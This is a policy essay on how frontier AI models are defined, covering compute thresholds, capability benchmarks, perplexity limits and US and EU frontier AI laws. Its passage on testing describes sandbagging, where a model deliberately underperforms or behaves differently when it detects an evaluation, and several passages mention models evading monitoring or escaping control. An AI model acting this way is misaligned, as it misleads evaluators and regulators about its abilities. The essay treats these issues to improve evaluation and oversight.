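Hooker is the best-known critic of the idea that training compute tracks capability. Some of her evidence comes from small models that outperform much larger ones. For example, Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with only 4.5% of the parameters. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a model with fewer parameters was not necessarily trained with less compute.

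Hooker's argument about prediction is harder to answer. To choose a threshold, a regulator has to know roughly which abilities appear at which scale, and researchers have a poor record of forecasting this. She points out that neither the executive order nor the EU's Act justified its number. Regulators waste scarce staff on harmless models if the number is too low, and the rule does almost nothing if it is too high. She proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically to cover a certain percentile of each year's models, based on an index of several measures instead of compute alone.

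Hooker wrote the essay as head of Cohere For AI, the research arm of a company that sells language models, and Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* makes the same case to policymakers. But not all developers have taken that position. Pistillo and colleagues note that OpenAI suggested a threshold based on capability or compute in 2023, and that Microsoft said a compute threshold might be "the best option on offer today".

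Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges what thresholds are for. They see compute as an easy first filter that regulators can use to choose which models to examine more closely. Tests of the model itself should then determine which safeguards it needs. The filter has to work early, so it can't rely on test results or numbers of users. Outsiders such as cloud providers can also check compute without seeing how a model works. And because compute costs money, a high threshold leaves out universities and small companies. They acknowledge that rising efficiency is a reason to lower a threshold over time, but they also see reasons to raise one, for instance if models just above it prove harmless.

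This defence works well for harmless models above the threshold. Their developers have to run some tests and write some reports, and the regulator can then drop any further requirements. It works less well for dangerous models below the threshold, because they never get the closer look. Efficiency gains, distillation and inference compute all make it more likely that a dangerous model will fall below the threshold. The EU has a partial remedy. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to a risky model that the threshold misses, and the Commission can consider benchmark results and user numbers.

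Compute is therefore more useful for predicting where a new ability will appear first than for controlling who has it later. Toner and Fist expected new abilities to emerge first in the models that take the most compute to develop. Epoch AI likewise concludes that companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably cannot make up the whole difference through efficiency. This conclusion is about a company's total compute, most of which goes to experiments, so it only indirectly supports a threshold for a single model. Toner and Fist also warned that strict requirements tied to a compute threshold would encourage developers to look for ways to stay under it.

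California's government received similar advice. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and $100 million, and asked a group of academics for guidance on frontier AI. The group's response, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), concluded that compute thresholds "should not be used alone" and that, if lawmakers use them at all, they may work best as an initial filter.

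The group gave five reasons. Models for text, images and other kinds of data need very different amounts of compute. Efficiency gains would require frequent updates to the threshold. Compute does not reflect how people distribute and use a model. Developers are moving compute from training to inference. Distillation and synthetic data complicate the accounting. The group recommended choosing a measure to suit the purpose of each rule, such as test results for preventing misuse or numbers of users for preventing widespread disruption. It also wanted lawmakers to be able to replace the measure itself, not only the threshold number. The draft drew more than 60 responses. Those that discussed compute thresholds disagreed about whether to keep them, but all accepted that the thresholds have significant flaws.

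In a 2026 study, Ansari also keeps compute thresholds as a first screen, but argues that governments need separate rules for what happens after training. Ansari assesses 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of a model, and finds that 15 could build on technology that commercial providers already run. None would be adequate against a government determined to evade them, and many become less effective once people can download a model and run it on their own machines.

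## Can the frontier be defined by what models can do?

Compute thresholds use training compute as a stand-in for ability, so an alternative is to define the frontier by ability directly. A relative definition compares a model with the best ones available, while an absolute definition covers any model with a specified ability, such as helping a novice to build a biological weapon.

### Relative and absolute definitions

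At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which define frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models. Read literally, this definition covers only the leading model and any others that match it.

Other relative definitions allow a frontier model to trail the best one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent audits of AI developers, covering general-purpose models and systems "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art".

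These one-year rules can produce different results when a company doesn't release its best model. The Forum's rule compares models only with widely deployed ones. Brundage and colleagues refer to the state of the art, and they want auditors to examine models that a company uses only internally. They also recommend closer scrutiny for the leading companies than for the rest of the group.

Absolute definitions come mainly from the safety frameworks that AI companies publish, which set out in advance what a company will do if a model becomes dangerous. A technical report by the Frontier Model Forum gives a typical example, the ability to help people with basic technical training create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Evaluators can test for this by asking two groups of novices to simulate key steps in a biological attack, one with the model's help and one without.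 The difference in success rates measures how much the model contributes.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), most company frameworks use capability thresholds because they are a compromise between compute thresholds and limits on risk itself. Capabilities are more closely tied to actual harm than compute, which the Forum recommends only as a first filter, and capability thresholds are easier to apply than risk limits. Aviation regulators can set a maximum probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have long records of failures, but AI has no such record.

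The choice of definition matters a lot for open-weight models that trail the leaders. Suppose that in December 2026 a developer publishes the weights of a model that performs as well as the best models of April 2026, and suppose those April models could already give a novice serious help with a biological weapon. The table shows how each definition would classify the new model on release and six months later, if the leaders keep improving.

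| Definition | December 2026 (8 months behind) | June 2027 (14 months behind) |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, read literally | Not frontier | Not frontier |
| Frontier Model Forum's 12-month rule | Frontier | Not frontier |
| Brundage and colleagues' one-year rule | Frontier | Not frontier |
| Threshold for help with biological weapons | Covered | Covered |

The one-year rules, like a relative compute threshold, stop covering a model that is still as dangerous as before, so the absolute definition fits this risk better. If the April models had lacked the dangerous ability, the absolute definition would never have covered the new model, but both one-year rules would still have covered it in December.

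Relative definitions are better at covering abilities that nobody thought to list, so they suit duties such as general testing and reporting, which are partly meant to discover new dangers.

Some company frameworks consider both what a model can do and how it compares with other models. Meta's 2025 framework, which the Frontier Model Forum cites as an example of an "outcome-based" approach, starts from specific catastrophes and bases its threshold on whether a model could uniquely enable someone to cause one. The word "uniquely" makes the threshold depend on other models, so a trailing open-weight model with a dangerous ability might fall outside it if several available models already give the same help.

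### Measuring breadth and ability

A definition based on ability needs a way to measure ability, and most of these definitions also require the model to be general-purpose. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed method for applying the EU's definition of a general-purpose model. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, published it as an external study, so it does not state the Commission's position. It does not cover which general-purpose models carry systemic risk.

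The framework treats breadth as competence across several mental abilities. Burden and colleagues begin with 14 abilities drawn from research on human and artificial intelligence, including memory, navigation, planning and social interaction. They keep the four they consider most relevant:

- attention and search, which means finding the relevant items in a body of information
- comprehension and expression
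- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction, which includes generalising from examples
- quantitative and logical reasoning

They leave out physical movement, for example, because a model can do many demanding tasks without it. They accept that other researchers could defend a different selection.

Models that cannot take instructions for varied tasks, such as credit-scoring or weather-forecasting models, are excluded before any testing. A language model that only returns probabilities for listed options, such as GPT-6 Luna Decisions, is harder to classify. It can answer multiple-choice questions about logic, but its output cannot show that it can express an idea.

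The remaining models take a test called ADeLe, short for Annotated Demand Levels. A score of 80% on an ordinary benchmark means little unless the difficulty of the questions is known, and a single question can require several abilities. A long word problem, for instance, requires both reading and arithmetic. ADeLe therefore gives every question a separate difficulty level for each ability. A language model assigns the levels by following written rubrics, and human reviewers have checked its work. The test contains more than 16,000 questions from existing benchmarks.

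To measure a model's reasoning, evaluators group test questions by the level of reasoning they require. They discard any question that demands more of another ability than of reasoning, since the model might fail it for an unrelated reason. They then calculate the model's success rate at each level. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly at level 2, 70% at level 3, 50% at level 4 and 20% at level 5, its reasoning ability is 4, the level at which it succeeds half the time.

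When researchers used the resulting profile to forecast which new questions a model would get right, the forecasts scored at least 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Burden and colleagues also want to tie the levels to human performance, so that one person in ten can answer a question at level 1, one in a hundred at level 2 and one in a thousand at level 3. Measuring this directly is practical for the lower levels, but at level 5 researchers would need to test about 100,000 people to expect a single correct answer. Burden and colleagues suggest extrapolating from easier questions or recruiting experts, so the human comparison would be least certain for the strongest models.

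The last step combines the four abilities into one measure of generality. Suppose one model scores 4 on every ability and another scores 5, 5, 5 and 1. Both have an ordinary average of 4, but the harmonic mean, which penalises low scores, is 4 for the first model and 2.5 for the second. A regulator could instead require a minimum score on at least three of the four abilities. If that minimum were 4, the second model would pass despite its score of 1.

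For real language models the type of average made little difference, because their abilities were fairly even:

| Model | Ordinary average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 | 2.26 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.73 | 3.70 |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | 3.84 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 14B | 4.13 | 4.09 |
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | 5.19 |

The choice of threshold matters much more. Burden and colleagues leave that choice to policymakers but find that a threshold of 3 to 3.5 includes many weaker models, while 4.5 excludes nearly every model except o1. They describe 4 as a sensible middle value that captures models people intuitively regard as general-purpose, such as GPT-4o. But GPT-4o averages 3.90, so it would narrowly miss that threshold.

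A threshold of 4 would be hard to defend in law, because it would count a distilled model with 14 billion parameters as general-purpose but not GPT-4o. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4o took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, enough for the EU to presume systemic risk. GPT-4o probably falls short because the four abilities favour models trained to reason step by step, and it came before that method was common. A slightly lower threshold would include GPT-4o, but any fixed threshold will have models close to it on both sides.

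### Why fixed scores age

Even a well-chosen score stops identifying the frontier as models improve. The knowledge test MMLU, for example, can no longer separate a leading model from one that is two years old. According to Understanding AI, a newsletter, GPT-3 had the best score, 43.9%, when researchers published the test in 2020. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%.

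Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many disciplines, was meant to stay difficult for longer. In the January 2025 paper by Phan and colleagues that introduced it, the best model scored 8%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Fable used tools, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but tools alone could not account for such a large rise. If a law passed in early 2025 had defined frontier models as those scoring above 50%, it would have covered no models at first. It would now cover the leading models and would probably soon cover many weaker ones.

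This is a problem for relative definitions, which need a test that the best models have not yet mastered. An absolute threshold does not have to move if the score still corresponds to the same danger, but ageing benchmarks make it harder to show that a model is below it. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that companies justify releasing a model partly by showing that its abilities, and so its risks, do not exceed some limit. A low score on a hard test is good evidence of that. Once models do well on every available test, developers can no longer use those tests to show where the models' abilities end. One possible replacement is testing models on problems that nobody has solved.

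Tests also age when their questions leak. If the questions appear in a model's training data, its score may reflect memory rather than ability. Burden and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators monitor for leaks and replace questions regularly.

### Combining benchmarks into an index

A composite index lets evaluators add harder tests without starting a new scale. The best known, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), uses item response theory, a statistical method that examiners developed to compare people who have taken different tests. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a guide to the method, explains that the index places models and benchmarks on one scale, even if no model has been run on every benchmark.

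In its basic form, the method assumes that

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s determines how sharply scores rise with capability. This is the formula that the discriminative spam filter used to turn a score into a probability. Take s as 1. A model with a capability of 3 should score 88% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 1, and 12% on one with a difficulty of 5. If a newer model takes only the harder benchmark and scores 50%, its capability must be 5. The formula then predicts that it would score 98% on the easier test, so there is no need to run it.

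In practice, nobody knows the capabilities or difficulties in advance, so software finds the values that best fit all the known scores. This works only if enough models have taken overlapping tests. The published index uses a different numerical scale, on which Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored about 154 in November 2025.

An index makes a relative definition easier to apply because it can show roughly how many months one model trails another. It also reveals a weakness in the one-year rules, which cover a wider range of abilities when progress is fast. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did over the previous two years, so a one-year lag now amounts to almost twice as many points as it did before.

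Measurement error is also too large for a precise legal limit. The uncertainty range for Gemini 3 Pro's score was 151.5 to 158.4, so if the limit were 155, a regulator could not say with confidence whether the model was above or below it. A single score also combines different skills. A model with an average overall score could still be unusually good at cyberattacks, so an index is a poor substitute for testing for a specific danger.

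### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. It needs no exam questions, and it can keep improving long after models have mastered an ordinary benchmark.

Suppose a model gives the correct tokens in a four-token text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The surprise of each token, measured in bits, is the number of times you would have to halve 1 to reach its probability. The four surprises are 1, 2, 3 and 2 bits, which add up to 8 and average 2. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the average surprise, or 2² = 4. The model's average uncertainty is the same as in a choice between four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

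The average surprise is the loss described earlier, except that developers normally calculate the loss using natural logarithms instead of bits. Two bits correspond to a loss of about 1.39.

Perplexity depends on how software divides the text into tokens. If another model split the same text into two longer tokens and gave the whole text the same probability, the total surprise would still be 8 bits. The average would be 4 bits per token and the perplexity would be 16, even though the two models predict the text equally well. Perplexity also depends on the text chosen, since computer code is usually more predictable than a novel.

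### OpenAI's proposal and Anthropic's reply

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed perplexity as a shared measure for the industry. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most modern AI methods use intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. He therefore sees tracking progress in prediction as the key to understanding progress in AI.

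He wants developers to agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has reached a concrete milestone. To start the process, OpenAI published its own models' losses on internal code kept out of the training data, measured before post-training.

The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. With natural logarithms, these losses correspond to a typical probability for the correct token of 37% for GPT-3.5, 47% at a loss of 0.76, and about 50% at 0.70. Small changes in loss can accompany large changes in what a model can do.

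Progress has also become much faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, calculates that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one.

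Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and lead author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes the proposal, publishes Anthropic's own losses and offers to work on shared measures. He calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, but identifies three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

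The most important is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. Kaplan compares OpenAI's losses with Anthropic's own capability index, which is based on Epoch AI's method:

| Model | Loss before post-training | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four, yet it scores below both o1 and o3. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

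The second drawback is that developers can change the loss without changing what a model can do, for instance by choosing different training data or a different test format. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produced the letter Z could still be very capable, but it would have infinite perplexity because it would give some correct tokens a probability of zero. An auditor would easily notice that trick, but would find it harder to judge a company that changed its training objective or its tokens for reasons that might be legitimate.

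Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes a related problem in Anthropic's reply. Companies could keep looking for better training methods while the limit was in force. If they later lifted or broke the limit, they could use everything they had learned at once and recover much of the progress it had delayed.

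Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives some evidence on how much a limit on perplexity would slow progress. It compared open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity, and found that their scores on Epoch AI's index still rose 52% as fast as the best open-weight scores overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If that held for the leading companies, such a limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, partly because companies facing a limit would put more effort into other methods.

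Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that the loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came after pre-training. It also reports doubts about the data, including a concern that OpenAI may not have fully corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens.

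Pachocki anticipated several of these objections. According to Larsen and colleagues, he acknowledged that companies' figures are hard to compare, that perplexity is not tied to specific dangers, that it misses progress outside pre-training, and that nobody knows how low it can go. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal as a starting point, because a temporary slowdown would buy time and companies could improve the standard later. They also think an outside body could fairly easily build a shared test set, which would make the figures comparable. Each company now uses its own code, so outsiders can compare how quickly two companies' losses are falling but can't tell which company has the better model.

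A limit on perplexity would account for gains in pre-training efficiency, which a compute threshold does not. But no known rule converts a loss of 0.70 into a particular ability to design a virus or break into a network, so perplexity has the same weakness that Hooker identified in compute.

Kaplan would rather combine measures of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. His post also raises the possibility of placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. OpenAI's proposal does not say who would decide whether a company had crossed a limit.

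### The difficulty of testing a model

Measuring ability takes longer than counting operations and can't be done until the model exists. By the time tests reveal a dangerous ability, the company has paid for the training and has a file of weights that someone could steal. Loss is a partial exception because scaling laws can forecast it, but the forecast doesn't include what reinforcement learning will add.

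Scores also depend on how evaluators run the model. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, describes results on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a model's code is good enough to add to a real software project. Fable 5.2 cost $44.70 per task at its maximum effort setting and $6.72 at "High". It scored lower at the maximum setting than at the second-highest, so evaluators cannot find a model's best performance simply by giving it the most computing power. Comparisons between companies can also be uneven. Fable's leading score of 49.1% came from its second-highest setting, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 41.1% at a medium one.

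Prompts and tools have similar effects. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* makes separate forecasts for agents with basic software around them and for agents whose developers have worked to improve their prompts, tools and instructions, though the model can be the same in both cases. A capability threshold therefore has to specify the test conditions, or a developer could stay below it by testing with a poor set-up.

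The right test conditions depend on the kind of definition. Burden and colleagues recommend fixed settings and the same tools for every model, which is fair for ranking them. Tests for a dangerous ability, however, should measure what a determined user could achieve, and the best set-up for that may differ from model to model. Evaluators looking for the upper limit have to try many set-ups, and they can't be sure that someone else won't find a better one after release.

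Evaluators must also decide which version of a model to test. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Evaluators who test Fable could find little dangerous ability because the safeguards block the answers. That result would indicate what Fable's ordinary users could do, but not what a thief who obtained the weights or the vetted organisations that use Mythos could do. For an open-weight model, only a test without safeguards is informative, because any user can remove them.

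Finally, a model may do worse on a test than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer might train it to fail certain questions to avoid a legal duty, or the model might perform worse when it detects a test. Burden and colleagues recommend controlled test environments with restricted access. These make it harder for a developer to prepare a model for particular questions, but they do not prevent the model from behaving differently when it detects a test. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors give the model extra training to bring out hidden abilities, and inspect the original training data and methods. This requires far more access than running a benchmark through a public website. Without that access, a low score is only weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, though a high score can still show that it has one.

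## Which models do frontier AI laws cover?

Lawmakers have mostly defined frontier models by training compute. Several laws and bills combine compute with another test, such as what a model can do, what it cost or how much its developer earns. The second test widens a law's coverage if a model has to pass only one of the two, and narrows it if the model must pass both.

An imaginary language model called Tern will show how much the wording matters. A company with annual revenue of $200 million finished Tern in late 2026 and sells it in the EU and across the United States. Training it took 4 × 10²⁵ operations and cost about $56 million at the chip speed, utilisation and $2 per chip-hour price assumed earlier.

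### Two definitions in one executive order

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, gave two definitions of "dual-use foundation models". *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, quotes both. The broad one covered models trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision, with at least tens of billions of parameters and uses in many contexts. They also had to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that they would. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts to make weapons of mass destruction, automating cyberattacks and escaping human control through deception. A model with such abilities met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to stop people from using them.

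This describes the models that worried the government, but a developer could not apply it with confidence, because it takes judgement to decide what performance counts as "high" and how easy a modification has to be. The order therefore required the Department of Commerce to set technical conditions for the reporting rules and update them regularly. Until it did, the rules applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations", with the lower threshold described earlier for biological models.

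For ordinary models, the reporting rules then depended only on compute, so Tern would have been exempt even if it could help someone build a weapon. Both definitions lapsed when the order ended, but three states have since adopted the 10²⁶ threshold in the same words.

### How "or" widened SB 1047 and "and" narrowed it

The California legislature changed the definition of a "covered model" while it considered SB 1047, which Governor Newsom later vetoed. The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also covered any model trained with enough compute that people could reasonably expect it to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained above that threshold in 2024.

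The capability test was meant to account for gains in algorithmic efficiency. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a model trained in 2026 needs only about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations to match a 2024 model trained with 10²⁶. If it falls twofold a year, the figure is 2.5 × 10²⁵. Tern used more compute than either figure, so the May version would probably have covered it.

However, the test would have been awkward to apply. Grok-3, the first model known to have passed 10²⁶, came out in February 2025, so there was no suitable 2024 model to compare with. A regulator would have had to estimate how such a model would have scored.

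Critics argued that the bill would stifle innovation, and the state Assembly amended it repeatedly. The final version dropped the capability test and added a minimum training cost. To be covered, a model now had to use more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train, based on average cloud prices when training began.

At first the $100 million cost floor would have made no difference, because 10²⁶ operations cost about $139 million on the assumptions used for Tern. But computing gets cheaper. If the price halved, the same training run would cost about $69 million, and the bill would no longer cover the resulting model, even though it would be just as capable. A run would then need more than 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations to reach $100 million. If the price fell by 90%, it would need more than 7 × 10²⁶.

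| Model | May 2024 version: compute or capability | Final version: compute and cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, costing $150 million | Yes | Yes |
| 2 × 10²⁶ operations, costing $60 million after prices fall | Yes | No |
| Tern, if it matches a 2024 model trained with more than 10²⁶ | Yes | No |

The capability test in one version would have covered powerful models that needed little compute, while the cost floor in the other would have exempted developers whose large training runs had become cheap. The cost floor is harder to justify on safety grounds, since a model does not become less dangerous when chips get cheaper. It makes more sense as a way to protect small companies, which could otherwise have passed the 10²⁶ threshold as computing became affordable.

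The final bill also covered companies that modify other people's models. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model.

### The EU uses compute as evidence

The EU's AI Act uses compute differently. Under *Article 51*, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", judged by suitable technical methods such as benchmarks. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has them. As the Center for Data Innovation points out, the Act defines these capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. The legal standard therefore rises as those models improve, even though the compute threshold stays fixed.

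The developer of Tern has to notify the Commission, but it can contest the presumption at the same time. The European Commission's *Article 52* lets a developer argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The developer has to supply the evidence, and if the Commission finds it insufficient, the model keeps its classification. Under the Commission's guidelines, these arguments should rest on the model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

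Tern's developer could point out that the largest known training run used about 12 times as much compute as Tern's, and show that Tern scores well below the leading models. That might not be enough, because the test under Article 52 is whether a model presents systemic risk. A model that trails the leaders in late 2026 may still be more capable than any that existed when legislators chose the threshold.

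The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, with or without an alert from its scientific panel. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. The first three in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and training compute. Others include benchmark results and the number of users.

The user criteria have no equivalent in the American definitions. As published in 2024, the annex presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU's internal market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Commission must also consider the number of registered end users. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ operations and a software company builds it into an office package that millions of people use. The model is below the compute threshold, but a serious flaw could affect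 all those users at once, so the Commission would have reason to consider designating it.

User numbers indicate how far harm could spread, but not how likely or severe it would be. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* concludes that deployment information is usually not enough to define a category by itself, though it can help a regulator judge what kind of risk a model poses.

A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but only with new and detailed reasons. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

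### California, New York and Illinois

California passed a narrower law, SB 53, a year after the veto. AGORA's text of the statute, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model must be trained on a broad data set, designed for "generality of output" and adaptable to many distinct tasks. The last two conditions would exclude a specialised weather model, even one trained with 10²⁷ operations.

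This definition does not depend on how dangerous a model is. A developer cannot avoid the law by proving that its model is harmless, and the state cannot designate a dangerous model below the 10²⁶ threshold. The law uses "catastrophic risk" to determine what developers have to assess and report. It defines the term as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control.

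California's rules for counting compute also differ from the EU's. California counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The statute does not mention compute used to generate private training data, which the European Commission counts. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations for training and another 3 × 10²⁵ to generate private data. The EU total is 1.1 × 10²⁶. On a plain reading of SB 53, the total is 8 × 10²⁵, which is below California's threshold.

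SB 53 defines two categories of developers. A "frontier developer" has trained a frontier model, or has begun training one and intends to use that much compute, so a company can qualify before its model is finished. A "large frontier developer" also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the law's requirements apply to large frontier developers.

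The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same definitions as California's law, almost word for word. The table shows how the main duties in the three laws depend on the developer's size.

| Duty | Smaller frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
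| Publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes, within 15 days in California and 72 hours elsewhere | Same |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | No | Yes |
| Report on risks from using models inside the company | No | Yes |
| File a statement of ownership | No | In New York and Illinois |
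| Pay for an independent audit every year | No | In Illinois |

The legislature's June 2025 version of New York's law applied to large developers, which it defined by spending. According to the bill text on the New York State Senate website, a company qualified if it had trained at least one frontier model with a compute cost above $5 million and had spent more than $100 million on compute in total. That version also covered models distilled from frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports. The amendments dropped distilled models and replaced the spending test with California's revenue test.

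Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the new test narrows the group of large developers. For example, a start-up with no revenue might spend $150 million on training a frontier model. The original law would have treated it as a large developer, but the amended law imposes only the lighter duties because the start-up has no revenue.

New York's law also covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

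Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor start a year later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have effectively created a national standard, because leading developers will offer the same models in all of them.

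None of the three laws has a separate rule for fine-tuning like the one in SB 1047. Suppose a company downloads an open-weight model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and adds 4 × 10²⁵ of its own. The modified model is a frontier model, because its total includes the original run. But California and New York define a frontier developer by the compute the company itself used, so this company appears to have no duties under their laws. It would not count as a new provider under the EU's guidelines either, because it used less than a third of the original compute, though the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered it.

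### One model under seven tests

The next table applies each test to Tern. For Executive Order 14110, it uses the compute test that triggered the reporting rules.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Test for the model | Test for the developer | Covers Tern? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked in January 2025 | More than 10²⁶, or 10²³ for biological models | None | No |
| SB 1047, May 2024 | Never became law | More than 10²⁶, or similar performance to a 2024 model above 10²⁶ | None | Probably |
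| SB 1047, final | Vetoed in September 2024 | More than 10²⁶ and more than $100 million | None | No |
| EU AI Act | In force | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵, or designation | None | Yes, unless the developer rebuts the presumption |
| California SB 53 | In force | Foundation model above 10²⁶ | More duties above $500 million in revenue | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Same as California | Same as California | No |
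| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Same as California | Same as California | No |

Tern's developer therefore has to test the model for dangerous abilities and protect its weights under EU law, while the three American laws impose no requirements on it. The developer's revenue doesn't affect either result, because the EU's classification has no revenue test and the American revenue test applies only to companies that already have a frontier model.

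If the company trained a successor with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, it would become a frontier developer in the three states, with the lighter duties. If a business with $400 million in annual revenue then bought the company, their combined revenue would be $600 million and the heavier duties would apply, even if the buyer's own business had nothing to do with AI.

### Regulating developers instead of models

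Some researchers think regulation should mainly target companies. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this entity-based approach in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. A company's duties would depend on features such as its annual spending on AI research and development, not on the compute used for a particular model.

One argument for this is that a model's training compute has become a poor guide to its abilities, for the reasons described earlier. Changing training methods is also less likely to reduce a company's total spending. If a developer moves half its computing from pre-training to reinforcement learning, experiments or longer reasoning, a model's official compute total may fall, but the company's spending stays the same.

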